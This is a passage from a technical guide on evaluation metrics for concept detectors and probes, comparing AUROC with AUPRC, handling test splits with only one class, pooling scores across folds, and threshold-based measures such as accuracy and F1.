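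where the firing rate is the share of all inputs that score above the threshold, and the average again runs over the positives' scores. The formula follows from Bayes' rule, because the negatives' share of the flagged inputs is (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate / firing rate, and precision is 1 minus that share. In the ten-input example, counting inputs at the threshold as flagged, the four ratios are 0, 0, 0.417 and 0.833. Their average is 0.3125, and 1 − 0.6 × 0.3125 = 0.8125, as before.

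Both the ROC area and the precision-recall area penalize false positives that occur when the threshold is set at each positive's score. The precision-recall area also divides this penalty by the firing rate, the fraction of inputs flagged at that threshold, so a false positive counts for more when the detector flags few inputs. Prevalence enters only as a constant that is the same for every detector on a given test set.

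Suppose a test set has 10 positives and 990 negatives, and a detector ranks a negative just above a positive. Swapping the two adds 1/9,900, or about 0.0001, to AUROC wherever they are in the ranking. If they hold the first two places, the swap raises the precision at that positive from 1/2 to 1, which adds 0.05 to AUPRC. If they hold places 500 and 501, and the positive is the lowest-ranked of the ten, the swap adds 0.000004 to AUPRC, less than 1/12,000 as much.

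McDermott and colleagues state as a theorem that a correction at a higher score always adds more to AUPRC. That is nearly right, but their proof overlooks the fact that the swap changes the firing rate as well as the false-positive rate. When the j-th positive from the top moves up from place k + 1 to place k, and there are m positives, the exact gain is

j / (m × k × (k + 1)).

The AUPRC gain from swapping a negative with the positive directly below it can be larger further down the list if the top is mostly negatives. In a ranking of four negatives, five positives, one negative and one positive, the upper swap adds 0.0083 to AUPRC and the lower one adds 0.0091. The theorem holds whenever precision falls steadily down the list, as it does for most useful detectors, so this exception hardly affects the argument.

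They conclude that the choice should depend on which mistakes matter, not on rarity alone. They recommend AUROC when nobody knows how a model will be used, or when missed positives are very harmful, as in cancer screening, because those positives are the ones with low scores. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are a serious problem and fairness between groups is not a concern, as when choosing a few candidate molecules for expensive laboratory tests. A monitor that sends its highest-scoring conversations to a small team of reviewers is much like the molecule example, so their advice supports using AUPRC for it.

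They also filtered more than 1.5 million papers with keywords and language models, then read the remaining candidates themselves. They found 424 that made the general claim. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. The most often miscited paper argues that the precision-recall *curve* can be more informative under imbalance, not that the *area* is preferable. The area averages over all operating points, so readers can't use it to look up the one that interests them, as they can with the curve.

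One popular argument is that AUROC looks too optimistic when positives are rare. McDermott and colleagues reply that the size of the number is irrelevant to comparing models, because raising every AUROC to a high power would make the values look less flattering without changing their order. This is correct for comparisons, but less helpful to someone who has a single detector and only the size of its AUROC to judge whether it is good enough.

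### Groups with different prevalence

When a test set mixes groups, the extra weight on high scores can fall mostly on the group where the concept is more common. Suppose that 5% of prompts about computer security and 0.1% of prompts about cooking are malicious. If a detector's scores are calibrated probabilities, so that half of the inputs with a score of 0.5 are positive, for example, then at most 0.2% of the cooking prompts can score above 0.5, because more than half of those must be malicious. Most of the highest-scoring prompts are therefore about security, and AUPRC gives the most weight to mistakes on security prompts.

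McDermott and colleagues formalize this in a second theorem. If the scores are calibrated within the low-prevalence group, then as that group's prevalence approaches zero, the single correction that would raise AUPRC the most almost certainly involves two inputs from the higher-prevalence group.

They illustrated the effect with simulated scores for two groups, with prevalences of 5% and 1% and an AUROC of about 0.85. In one experiment, they repeatedly made the single correction that most improved the chosen measure. In another, they shuffled all the scores slightly, kept the best of a few shuffles, and repeated this 25 times. Selecting by AUROC improved both groups about equally. Selecting by AUPRC mostly improved the high-prevalence group, and in the shuffling experiment it lowered the AUROC of the low-prevalence group. But that experiment had only 100 inputs per group, so the low-prevalence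 group had a single positive. The direction of the effect is convincing because the theory predicts it, but its size in the simulation is a poor guide to its size on realistic test sets.

The evidence from real data is weaker. The experiments used models trained on four public datasets (on income, reoffending, bar exams and deaths in intensive care) and grouped the people in each by sex and by race, which gave eight comparisons. Each comparison tested whether models with a higher overall AUPRC favoured the high-prevalence group more than models with a higher overall AUROC did. The results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence, and went in the predicted direction where prevalence differed more. The rank correlation between the prevalence ratio and the size of the effect was 0.905, which is strong but comes from only eight points, two from each dataset.

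For concept detectors, the groups could be languages, topics or types of user. A researcher who picks a layer by its overall AUPRC may choose the one that works best for the groups where the concept is most common. Computing AUPRC separately for each group shows whether this has happened.

### Which area is better at telling detectors apart

Even a measure of the right thing may be too noisy to distinguish similar detectors. Beam compared AUROC and AUPRC for this by simulation. He raised the positives' scores in small steps and compared how much each area rose with how much it varied between random samples. AUROC was generally better at separating detectors of similar quality, but AUPRC was better when the detectors were already good and the positives were rare.

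That exception covers many of the probes in this field, which have AUROCs above 0.9 for rare concepts. However, the result depends on the assumption that a better detector raises the scores of all positives by the same amount. An improvement that mainly raises the scores of low-scoring positives would probably show up more clearly in AUROC than in the precision-recall area.

### Two tests for measures

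Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compared 18 measures that researchers have used or could use to test whether a neuron or latent matches its assigned concept. They reasoned that the correct concept should score higher than one that is too narrow or too broad. If a neuron responds to pets, "pet" should score higher than both "dog" and "animal".

They turned this into two tests. The missing-labels test removes a random half of the correct concept's positive labels, which imitates a concept that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random positive labels until there are twice as many, which imitates a concept that is too broad. The measure should fall in both tests, and they counted the share of neurons for which it fell by more than 0.001. A measure passed if this share was above 90% on both tests, for real neurons in eight settings with image and language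 models and for simulated neurons that match their concept perfectly.

Five measures passed: F1, intersection over union (a close relative of F1), Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC. AUROC failed. This result resembles the verdict that McDermott and colleagues dispute, but the measures' names leave out an important detail.

### Two directions of prediction

To compare a neuron with a concept, we compare the neuron's activation on each input with the concept's label on that input. Either can serve as the truth. A probe study treats the label as the truth and the activation as the score, to measure how well the detector predicts the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues mostly do the reverse, because they see an explanation as a prediction of the neuron's behaviour. They call an input positive if the neuron is highly active on it, and use the concept label as the score.

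Reversing the direction swaps false positives with false negatives, and therefore precision with recall. Accuracy, F1 and correlation stay the same, but the areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves change. The AUROC of a probe study is therefore the paper's "Inverse AUC", not its "AUC", and the AUPRC of a probe study is the paper's "Inverse AUPRC".

| Name in the paper | Treated as the truth | Missing labels | Extra labels | Known concepts |
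|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | Neuron | 95% | 59% | 0.77 |
| Inverse AUC (AUROC in probe studies) | Concept | 53% | 100% | 0.76 |
| AUPRC | Neuron | 96% | 99% | 0.84 |
| Inverse AUPRC (AUPRC in probe studies) | Concept | 99% | 96% | 0.69 |
| Accuracy | Either | 24% | 70% | 0.72 |
| F1 | Either | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| Correlation | Either | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |

The two middle columns show the average pass rates on real neurons. The last column comes from another experiment, described below.

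In the direction that probe studies use, AUROC easily detects extra labels but often fails to detect missing ones. In the other direction, it fails the extra-labels test instead. AUPRC passes both tests when it runs from the concept to the neuron, which is not the direction probe studies use, so a probe study can't cite this result in support of its own AUPRC. Oikarinen and colleagues class the probe-study version as borderline because it failed the extra-labels test on simulated neurons that were active on half of the inputs. That failure isn't a concern for rare concepts, because it arises when doubling the labels of such a neuron makes nearly every input positive, and precision is then close to 1 regardless of the detector's output.

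### A detector that is too broad

If the concept being tested is too narrow, the detector also fires on inputs outside it. Suppose researchers are testing a latent as a detector of dogs. It fires on 1,000 of 100,000 inputs, including every dog and every cat, always with the same strength. Of those 1,000 inputs, 500 are dogs.

Recall is 1, and the false-positive rate is 500/99,500, or about 0.005. The formula for yes-or-no detectors gives

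AUROC = (1 + 1 − 0.005) / 2 = 0.9975.

But the latent's precision is 0.5, since half of the inputs it flags contain no dog. Its AUPRC is also 0.5, because recall goes from 0 to 1 in a single step at that precision. A perfect dog detector would score 1 on both measures, so the latent's excessive breadth lowers its AUPRC by 0.5 and its AUROC by only 0.0025.

Removing labels lowers AUROC less when the latent is rarer. In simulations by Oikarinen and colleagues, removing half of the labels lowered AUROC by 0.17 for neurons active on half of the inputs, by 0.026 at 10%, by 0.0025 at 1%, and by 0.0003 at 0.1%, which is below their cutoff of 0.001. On real neurons, AUROC passed the missing-labels test every time on a set of bird photographs in which each concept covered at least 5% of the images. It passed for only 21% of the final-layer neurons of a model trained on ImageNet, where each single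 class covers 0.1% of the images.

The result depends on the cutoff, which one could object is arbitrary. With a cutoff of 0.0001 instead, AUROC would have passed for 78% of those ImageNet neurons. AUROC also correctly ranks the perfect detector above the broad one, but other differences between detectors can easily outweigh such a small gap. For example, a second latent that fires on 450 of the 500 dogs and on nothing else would have an AUROC of 0.95, well below the 0.9975 of the latent that doesn't distinguish dogs from cats. Its AUPRC would be 0.90, compared with 0.5 for the other latent.

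AUPRC reveals the problem only if the test set keeps its negatives. If researchers balance the classes by drawing 500 of the 99,500 negatives at random, they will get two or three cats on average, and the broad latent's AUPRC will be about 0.995. Weighting the sampled negatives to match their original number corrects the estimate on average, but it still depends on two or three cat images. Adding cats to the test set as hard negatives is a more direct remedy and also works for AUROC.

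AUROC's tolerance of false positives is an advantage when annotators have missed examples of the concept. If the latent detects only dogs but the annotators overlooked half of them, the scores are the same as if the unlabelled dogs were real false positives, and AUROC's near-perfect score is then more accurate than the precision-recall area. Oikarinen and colleagues note that this often happens when a generative model supplies the positives and the negatives come from an ordinary dataset, which may contain unlabelled examples of the concept. No measure can distinguish missing labels from real false positives, so someone has to inspect the examples counted as false positives.

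### Neurons with known concepts

The last column of the table comes from neurons whose concepts are known in advance, such as the output neurons of an image classifier. Oikarinen and colleagues used each measure to score every pairing of a neuron with a candidate concept, then checked how well it ranked the correct pairings above the incorrect ones, on a scale from about 0 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). Correlation did best, averaging 0.88 over ten settings. AUPRC as used in probe studies scored 0.69, lower than both its reverse version (0.84) and AUROC (0.76).

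The averages hide how much AUPRC's performance varied between settings. It beat AUROC in seven of the ten, often by 0.1 or more, but lost in the other three, twice by a wide margin. With the 1,000 ImageNet classes, all of equal prevalence, AUPRC scored 0.9999, the best of any measure. After Oikarinen and colleagues added broader classes that each combine several of the originals, it scored 0.11, while AUROC scored 0.81.

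The likely cause is that AUPRC's chance level changes with prevalence. An unrelated neuron would have an AUPRC of about 0.5 for a broad class that covered half of the images, compared with 0.001 for a single class. When all the pairings are ranked together, broad classes tend to rank higher because they are common. Prevalence may not be the whole explanation, because the drop was smaller (from 0.92 to 0.67) when a second model supplied the labels. The problem arises from comparing different concepts. Prevalence stays the same when researchers compare several detectors of one concept on one test set, so the seven settings where AUPRC won are probably a better guide for them.

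### Do the two papers conflict?

Oikarinen and colleagues write that AUROC is a poor choice for imbalanced data, and McDermott and colleagues write that imbalance is no reason to prefer AUPRC. One way to test the disagreement is to apply the second paper's formulas to the main AUROC failure described in the first. The latent that fires on dogs and cats has a false-positive rate of 0.005 at the positives' scores, or 0.0025 with ties counted as half, so its AUROC is 0.9975. Its firing rate is 0.01, so its AUPRC is 1 − 0.995 × (0.005/0.01), or 0.5, and the formulas predict the failure exactly. The two scores differ because AUROC divides the 500 false positives by the 99,500 negatives, while AUPRC divides them by the 1,000 flagged inputs.

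The papers therefore agree on the mathematics but judge measures for different purposes. McDermott and colleagues want to compare models before anyone knows how they will be used, and see no reason to value one corrected mistake above another. Oikarinen and colleagues want to know whether a neuron responds to a concept and to little else, so a false positive among the few inputs that activate the neuron matters far more to them than one far down the ranking. Their blanket warning about AUROC on imbalanced data goes too far, but AUROC is not always the right measure for interpreting latents.

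Of the two dog detectors, the latent that catches every dog along with 500 cats has the higher AUROC. It is the right choice for a first filter if a quick second check can remove the cats. The latent that misses 50 dogs but raises no false alarms has the higher AUPRC, and it is better if people have to review every alarm or if a researcher wants to claim that the latent represents dogs.

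## What should be done when a test split contains only one class?

A rare concept may be missing from a test split. AUROC is then undefined, and reporting a number such as 0.5 misleads readers more than leaving the entry blank. Researchers can often avoid this by splitting the data differently. If they can't, they can still use a threshold fixed beforehand to measure recall when every example is positive, or the false-positive rate when every example is negative.

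### Why AUROC has no value

AUROC is the number of positive-negative pairs that a detector ranks correctly, counting ties as half, divided by the total number of pairs. A split with 100 negatives and no positives has 0 × 100 = 0 pairs, so the formula gives 0/0. The ROC curve is also undefined, because recall is 0/0. Steinke and Zakynthinou write the formula as a sum over pairs and conclude that such a sample can't give a meaningful estimate of AUROC.

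Switching to the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) doesn't help. If the split has no positives, recall is still 0/0. If it has no negatives, every flagged input is a positive, so precision is 1 at every threshold and any detector gets a perfect AUPRC.

### How often it happens

If a share p of inputs is positive, a random split of n inputs contains no positives with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At 1% prevalence and 100 inputs, that is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

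| Inputs in the split | 10% prevalence | 1% prevalence | 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 0.004% | 37% |

To bring the risk of having no positives below 5%, a split needs about 3/p inputs, where p is the prevalence of the concept. At 1% prevalence, that is 300 inputs. With only 100, about 37% of splits contain no positives and another 37% contain exactly one, so almost three quarters have either no AUROC or one that depends on a single positive.

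Cross-validation makes the problem more likely, since every fold needs both classes. Suppose a dataset has 500 inputs, 5 of them positive, and a researcher splits them at random into five folds of 100. The chance that at least one fold has no positives is 96%.

A test split can also lack a class for reasons other than rarity. Splitting by group often produces one-class test sets because items in a group tend to share a label. In the Taboo experiment described earlier, all responses from one checkpoint have the same secret word, so a test fold consisting of a single "leaf" checkpoint contains no negatives for "leaf". Some datasets contain only one class to begin with, including 11 of the 18 that Fomin collected. When labels come from the model's own behaviour, a model that answers every question correctly leaves no positives for a detector of wrong answers.

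### What the software returns

The AUROC function in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, used to stop with an error when the labels contained only one class. Since December 2024, it has returned NaN ("not a number", a placeholder for a missing result) and printed a warning, according to the release notes in scikit-learn's *Version 1.6* (2024). The June 2026 notes, scikit-learn's *Version 1.9* (2026), list no further change to the function.

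This change can break scripts written for earlier versions that catch the error and skip the fold. After an upgrade there is no error to catch, so the NaN goes into the list of scores. NumPy's ordinary average of that list is then NaN, which is noticeable. The pandas library skips missing values by default, so it returns a normal-looking average that silently leaves out some folds.

Other libraries handle single-class splits differently. scikit-fingerprints' *auroc_score* documents a wrapper around scikit-learn's function for chemistry research, where such splits are common. The wrapper returns NaN by default, but users can choose an error or any fixed value, such as 0.5. (The page still describes raising an error as scikit-learn's normal behaviour, which is out of date.) TorchEval, a library for evaluating PyTorch models, returns 0.5 when the labels are all positive or all negative (PyTorch's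 *Source code for torcheval.metrics.functional.classification.auroc*).

TorchMetrics, a similar library, shows a third behaviour. Lightning AI's *AUROC*, its documentation page, has an example with four inputs and five classes, in which each class in turn counts as the positive one. The fifth class never occurs. The five AUROCs are 1, 1, 0.33, 0.33 and 0, and the default average includes the 0. The same four inputs therefore get different averages from different software:

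| Software | Result for the missing class | Average over classes |
|---|---|---|
| Lightning AI's TorchMetrics | 0 | 0.53 |
| PyTorch's TorchEval | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| scikit-learn 1.6, called once per class, missing values skipped | NaN | 0.67 |
| scikit-learn 1.6, called once per class, missing values kept | NaN | NaN |

Returning 0 is the worst of these choices because it implies that the detector ranked every positive example below every negative one, when there were no pairs to rank. TorchMetrics can weight each class by its number of examples, which gives the missing class no weight but also changes the weights of all the other classes. It's safer to request the separate scores and choose how to average them.

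### Should an undefined score count as 0.5?

Steinke and Zakynthinou also enter 0.5 for a one-class sample. They call the choice arbitrary and say any other value would do. The choice is harmless in their paper because they use it in proving a bound on how far a sample's AUROC is likely to be from the true AUROC, and the proof counts every one-class sample as a failure, whatever value it gets. In a table of results, the choice can change the average because the filled-in values are included in it.

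Suppose a researcher tests a detector on 20 concepts. Fifteen have an AUROC of 0.9 and five have no positives in the test set. If the researcher drops the five, the mean is 0.9. If each of them counts as 0.5, the mean is

(15 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.5) / 20 = 0.8.

The lower mean, 0.8, is misleading, although one could defend it as cautious because using 0.5, the chance level, gives the detector no credit where there is no evidence. Readers will take 0.8 as a measurement. They can't tell this detector from one that scored 0.8 on all 20 concepts, or from one that was tested on all 20 and did no better than chance on five. The mean would also rise if the researcher collected more data, even though the detector stayed the same.

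Filling in 0.5 also affects comparisons between detectors. Suppose two detectors have undefined AUROC on the same five of 20 concepts and score 0.90 and 0.86 on the rest. Their means become 0.80 and 0.77, which keeps the order but shrinks the difference by a quarter. If the undefined concepts differ between detectors, the order can change. A detector that scores 0.85 on all 20 concepts would rank above the one that scores 0.90 on 15, even though the second detector's performance on the other five is unknown.

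Dropping the undefined scores has a different drawback, which depends on what the scores represent. If they are from folds for a single concept, dropping them is mostly harmless. For a detector that doesn't change between splits, the expected AUROC of a random split with both classes equals the true AUROC, so the average over the defined splits is unbiased. Filling in 0.5 for the undefined splits pulls the average toward 0.5. With a true AUROC of 0.9, 1% prevalence and splits of 100 inputs, the average would be about 0.75.

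If the undefined scores belong to different concepts, dropping them changes what the mean measures, because the concepts with no positives are usually the rarest and may also be the hardest. If the detector's true AUROC on the five missing concepts were 0.7, the mean over all 20 would be 0.85, and the reported 0.9 would describe only the common concepts. The mean of the defined scores is still the better number to report, as long as the number of missing concepts appears with it.

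### Splitting so that both classes are present

Stratified splitting prevents most single-class test splits. It divides the positives and the negatives among the folds separately, so each fold gets nearly the same share of both. In the example with 500 inputs and 5 positives, each of the five folds would get one positive and 99 negatives.

Stratification takes almost no extra work, but it adds no information. Each fold's AUROC is now the share of 99 negatives that one positive outscores, and the experiment still has only five positives. Every fold also needs its own positive, so a researcher with three positives can use at most three folds.

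Groups make this harder, because a whole group has to go into one fold. Group-stratified splitting assigns groups to folds so that the class shares are as equal as possible across folds. The grouped split suggested earlier for the Taboo models does this, since every test fold contains all the secret words. The number of groups with positives limits how many folds can have positives. If only three of a dataset's 40 conversations contain the concept, at most three folds can have positives, no matter how many positive messages those conversations contain.

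scikit-learn 1.9 catches one version of this mistake. Its group-stratified splitter now raises an error if the researcher asks for more folds than there are groups. Five folds from the 40 conversations would pass that check and still leave at least two folds without positives, so researchers should count the classes in each fold themselves.

Validation data needs the same count, because AUROC can't help choose a layer or a penalty on a fold with only one class. Version 1.9 of scikit-learn also fixed how its logistic regression with built-in cross-validation handles folds with missing classes, which suggests that users run into such folds.

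Another option is to repeat the split many times with different random assignments and average the results, which removes some of the luck in how the examples fell into folds. For grouped data, scikit-learn 1.6 made this easier by adding an option to shuffle the groups. However, if the dataset has only five positives, 20 repeats all reuse those five, so dividing the spread between repeats by √20 would make the error bar far too small.

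Even without repeats, the spread between folds is a poor error bar. Robinson, Glen and Lee (2019), in *Validating the Validation*, simulated three-fold cross-validation with 300 well-behaved examples, nearly equal classes and a detector with a true AUROC of about 0.75. Only 79.7% of the nominal 95% intervals they computed from the three fold scores contained the true value. They attribute this to overlap between the folds' training sets.

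### Pooling the scores from all folds

A researcher can also pool the held-out scores from every fold and compute a single AUROC. A fold with no positives can then be included, because its negatives form pairs with positives from other folds.

Pooling scores across folds can mislead because each fold has its own detector, and their scores may be on different scales. Forman and Scholz warned about this in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies* (2010). Suppose the first fold's positives score 0.9 and 0.8 and its negatives 0.7 and 0.6, while the second fold's positives score 0.4 and 0.3 and its negatives 0.2 and 0.1. Each fold has an AUROC of 1. In the pooled list, the second fold's positives score below the first fold's negatives, so the positive scores higher in only 12 of the 16 positive-negative pairs, and the pooled AUROC is 0.75.

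Pooling can also make a useless detector look good. Suppose one fold has three positives and one negative, the other has one positive and three negatives, and all scores within each fold are equal. Each fold then has an AUROC of 0.5. If the first fold's scores are higher than the second's, nine of the positive-negative pairs between folds are ranked correctly and one is ranked incorrectly, while the six pairs within folds are ties. Counting each tie as half, the pooled AUROC is 12/16, or 0.75 again.

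Some of these shifts follow from the class counts themselves. Suppose a dataset has 10 positives and 90 negatives, and a probe scores every input with the share of positives in its training data. If we hold out one input at a time, a held-out positive leaves 9 positives among the other 99 inputs, so it scores 9/99, or 0.091. A held-out negative leaves all 10 positives, so it scores 10/99, or 0.101. Every positive scores below every negative, so the pooled AUROC is 0, even though the probe ignores its input. With ten stratified folds, each training set would have exactly 10% positives, so all the scores would tie and the AUROC would be 0.5, as it should be for an uninformative probe.

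Fomin's AUROC of 0.912 on omitted datasets is a pooled score of this kind. Pooling was nearly unavoidable because most of the datasets contain only one class and so have no AUROC of their own. But a different probe scored each dataset, and a probe trained without a large malicious dataset has fewer malicious prompts to learn from, which tends to lower its scores on that dataset. Some of the drop from 0.996 may therefore come from the pooling and not from the probes' failure to generalize.

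Researchers can safely pool scores across test splits when one fixed detector produced them all, because the scores are on the same scale. For example, someone who trains a probe once and tests it on 12 languages can pool the scores from all 12. The pooled AUROC then also compares positives in one language with negatives in another, which matters for a monitor that uses a single threshold for all languages.

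### Leaving out one pair at a time

Leave-pair-out validation doesn't require positives in every fold, and it avoids the problem of scale because the same detector scores both examples in each comparison. It holds out one positive and one negative, trains the detector on everything else, and scores the two held-out examples. After repeating this for every positive-negative pair, it estimates AUROC as the fraction of pairs in which the positive scores higher, counting ties as half. The estimate is defined as long as the dataset has at least one example of each class to test and enough left over for training.

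This method requires one training run for each pair of a positive and a negative example. That means 2,475 runs with 5 positives and 495 negatives, and 9,900 with 10 and 990. This is trivial for difference-in-means, since removing an example only changes an average slightly. For a probe that takes a minute to train, 9,900 runs would take almost a week on one machine. Using a random sample of pairs takes less compute but gives a noisier estimate.

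If the data is grouped, the researcher has to exclude the entire groups of both held-out examples from training, or the detector may recognize the group rather than the concept. The method also gives no ROC curve, because scores from different pairs come from different detectors. Even thousands of pairs share the same few positives, so the number of pairs is a poor guide to the precision of the result.

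### Borrowing the missing class

If a dataset contains only malicious prompts, adding benign ones from another source makes AUROC computable. But as with Fomin's one-sided datasets, a high value may only mean that the detector can tell the two sources apart.

One check is to treat one of two benign datasets as positive and compute the detector's AUROC, which should be close to 0.5. If the detector separates benign chat messages from benign emails with an AUROC of 0.9, then an AUROC of 0.9 for malicious chat messages against benign emails is no evidence that it detects malice. It also helps to borrow negatives from several sources and report each AUROC separately. If the values range from 0.7 to 0.99, the result depends mostly on the source of the negatives.

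A better solution is to make matched negatives, for instance by editing each malicious prompt as little as possible until it is harmless. This takes more work, and if a language model rewrites only the negatives, its style will predict the label. Having the model also rewrite the positives, without changing their meaning, would remove much of the difference in style.

### Test sets that really have one class

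Sometimes a researcher wants a one-class test set. They can measure a monitor's false-positive rate on a large collection of ordinary conversations and its recall on a collection of known attacks.

Both need a threshold that the researcher fixed beforehand on other data. On a test set that contains only attacks, any detector reaches 100% recall if the threshold is low enough, so recall at a threshold chosen on that set isn't evidence that the detector works.

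Suppose a threshold had a false-positive rate of 1% on validation data. The detector then flags 46 of 2,000 benign emails from a new source (2.3%, with a 95% interval of about 1.7% to 3.1%). This result is useful because it shows that the threshold doesn't carry over to emails. If the detector flags none of 300 benign emails, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

An all-positive set and an all-negative set together give a recall and a false-positive rate, but they don't replace a proper test set. If the attacks are all chat messages and the benign inputs are all emails, both rates may reflect the difference between chat and email rather than between attacks and benign inputs. Negatives borrowed from another dataset have the same weakness.

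### When a split has only a few of one class

When a fold has only one or two positives, its AUROC can be almost as uninformative as an undefined one, but software gives no warning. For example, a fold with two positives and one negative has only two positive-negative pairs, so without ties its AUROC can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. A detector that ranks examples at random gets each of these values a third of the time.

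Robinson and colleagues found such folds in a well-known comparison of methods for predicting whether a chemical compound is active in a laboratory test, or assay. The original researchers used three folds for each of about 1,300 assays and kept similar compounds in the same fold, which prevents leakage but makes the folds unequal. For one assay, a neural network had these results:

| Fold | Active compounds | Inactive compounds | Pairs | AUROC |
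|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 18 | 324 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 0.56 |

The original comparison weighted the folds equally, which gives a mean AUROC of 0.42 and looks worse than chance. Weighting each fold by its number of pairs gives 0.68. Robinson and colleagues calculate that a random classifier's AUROC on the second fold has a standard deviation of 0.41, and they call any result on that fold essentially meaningless. Even the first fold is weak evidence, with an interval of 0.49 to 0.84.

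A second assay shows how one example can decide a comparison between methods:

| Fold | Active compounds | Inactive compounds | Neural network | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 3 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 29 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 29 | 6 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Mean | | | 0.57 | 0.67 |

The support vector machine, an older type of classifier, has a mean AUROC 0.10 higher than the neural network's, but a single inactive compound accounts for the entire lead. It is the only inactive compound in the second fold, so the AUROC there is the share of the 29 active compounds that score higher than it. The support vector machine ranked 28 of them above it, and the neural network ranked 18. Without that fold, the means are 0.53 and 0.54. (The paper's text describes the lone compound as active, but the counts in its table show that it was inactive.) Robinson and colleagues could not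 compute an interval for this fold, because one example gives no information about how much its class varies.

These aren't isolated cases. In 165 of the assays, at least one test fold was 90% or more active compounds.

A quick way to judge a small fold is to calculate how often a useless detector would get a perfect AUROC on it. With m positives, n negatives and no ties, the probability is 1 divided by the number of ways to choose m items out of m + n. That is 1/3 for two positives and one negative, 1/20 for three of each, and 1/30 for 29 positives and one negative. If the probability is above 5%, even a perfect AUROC from that fold alone would not be convincing.

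When there are only a few positives, reporting each one's result separately is often clearer. "The three positives outscored 95%, 88% and 41% of the negatives" is only slightly longer than "an AUROC of 0.75" and shows how few positives the score is based on.

### Bootstrap resamples with one class

Vera trained probes to predict, from a model's activations just before it starts to answer, whether the answer will be correct. The evaluation ran into the problem, mentioned earlier, of bootstrap resamples without positives. For Mistral-7B on AQUA-RAT, a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems, the table gives a test AUROC of 0.74 but has two dashes in place of the confidence interval.

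When asked for a direct answer, the model answered only 13 of the 200 problems (6.5%) correctly. A 20% test split has 40 problems, so it probably contained two or three correct answers. If it had three, each bootstrap resample would miss all of them with probability (37/40)⁴⁰, or 4%. If it had two, the probability would be 13%. Out of 1,000 resamples, roughly 44 would have no AUROC in the first case and 129 in the second, and in many programs a single NaN makes the whole interval NaN.

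Vera explains why the interval is missing and notes that this "does not affect the point estimate". That is true, but an interval matters more for this estimate than for any other in the table. With three positives and 37 negatives, the standard error of a useless detector's AUROC is about 0.18, so values from roughly 0.16 to 0.84 are compatible with chance. The reported 0.74 falls within that range, so it is no evidence that the activations predict correctness for this model and benchmark. Vera also chose among seven penalty strengths using AUROC on a validation set that was just as small.

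Resampling the positives and negatives separately, as the pROC package does by default, would have produced an interval, but not a good one. Drawing three times with replacement from three positives gives only ten different combinations, so the interval would depend on very few distinct cases.

The way answers were labeled may have caused the shortage of positives. AQUA-RAT problems have five answer options, so guessing would get about 20% right. Vera counted an answer as incorrect if the program couldn't find exactly one valid option in it, so an accuracy of 6.5% suggests that many answers were unreadable rather than wrong. Separating unreadable answers from wrong ones would make the label more meaningful, and forcing the model to choose an option would probably produce more positives.

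### A short procedure

1. Before training, count the positives and negatives in every validation and test split. In grouped data, also count the groups that contain each class.
2. If a split lacks a class, use stratified or group-stratified splitting, with fewer folds if necessary.
3. If the positives are too few even for that, use leave-pair-out validation, or train one detector and pool its scores over all the test data.
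4. If a test set has one class by design, report recall or the false-positive rate at a threshold fixed on other data.
5. Leave any remaining undefined AUROC blank. Average only the defined ones, and compare detectors only on cells where both have a value.

For the example with 20 concepts, the results could then read:

> Mean AUROC was 0.90 over 15 of 20 concepts (4 to 61 positives and 439 to 496 negatives per concept). AUROC was undefined for the other 5 concepts, which had no positives among the 500 test inputs.

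## How does AUROC compare with accuracy and other measures at a fixed threshold?

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks inputs, while accuracy, balanced accuracy and F1 measure its decisions at one threshold. A detector can rank inputs well and still make poor decisions because its threshold is too high or too low. Anyone who plans to run a detector as a monitor needs both kinds of measure.

### Accuracy, balanced accuracy and F1

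If 1% of inputs are positive, a detector that never flags anything has an accuracy of 99%. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by giving the two classes equal weight:

balanced accuracy = (recall + 1 − false-positive rate) / 2.

A detector that never flags anything gets a balanced accuracy of 0.5. Balanced accuracy has the same formula as the AUROC of a yes-or-no detector, given earlier, so the two measures are equal when both are computed from thresholded decisions.

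F1 ignores the negatives that the detector correctly leaves alone:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. A detector that never flags anything gets 0.

The table shows one detector at 1% prevalence, with an AUROC of 0.95 and bell-curve scores of equal spread. Only the threshold differs between the rows:

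| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above every score | 0 | 0 | 0.990 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Best for accuracy | 0.21 | 0.0008 | 0.991 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Best for F1 | 0.40 | 0.005 | 0.989 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Best for balanced accuracy | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.13 |

The best possible accuracy is only 0.001 higher than the accuracy of flagging nothing. The threshold that maximizes F1 catches 40% of the positives but is less accurate than flagging nothing.

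The measures give different results because they weight errors differently. Accuracy weights a missed positive and a false alarm equally. At 1% prevalence, balanced accuracy weights one missed positive as heavily as 99 false alarms, so the threshold that maximizes it flags 12% of the negatives. Few monitoring teams would deliberately choose either weighting.

F1 also changes with prevalence. A detector with a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.10 has an F1 of 0.84 when half of the inputs are positive, 0.59 when 10% are and 0.14 when 1% are. Its balanced accuracy is 0.85 in all three cases. The F1 of a detector that flags everything falls from 0.67 at 50% prevalence to 0.02 at 1%, so an F1 of 0.6 can be worse than flagging everything on one test set and excellent on another.

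### Choosing the threshold on the test data

All three measures look better than they should if the researcher picks the threshold that maximizes them on the test set. Suppose a test set has two positives and eight negatives, and the detector's scores are random. There are 45 equally likely ways for the positives to fall in the ranking. Averaging over all of them gives:

| Measure | Threshold set to flag the top two inputs | Best threshold on the test set |
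|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.68 | 0.82 |
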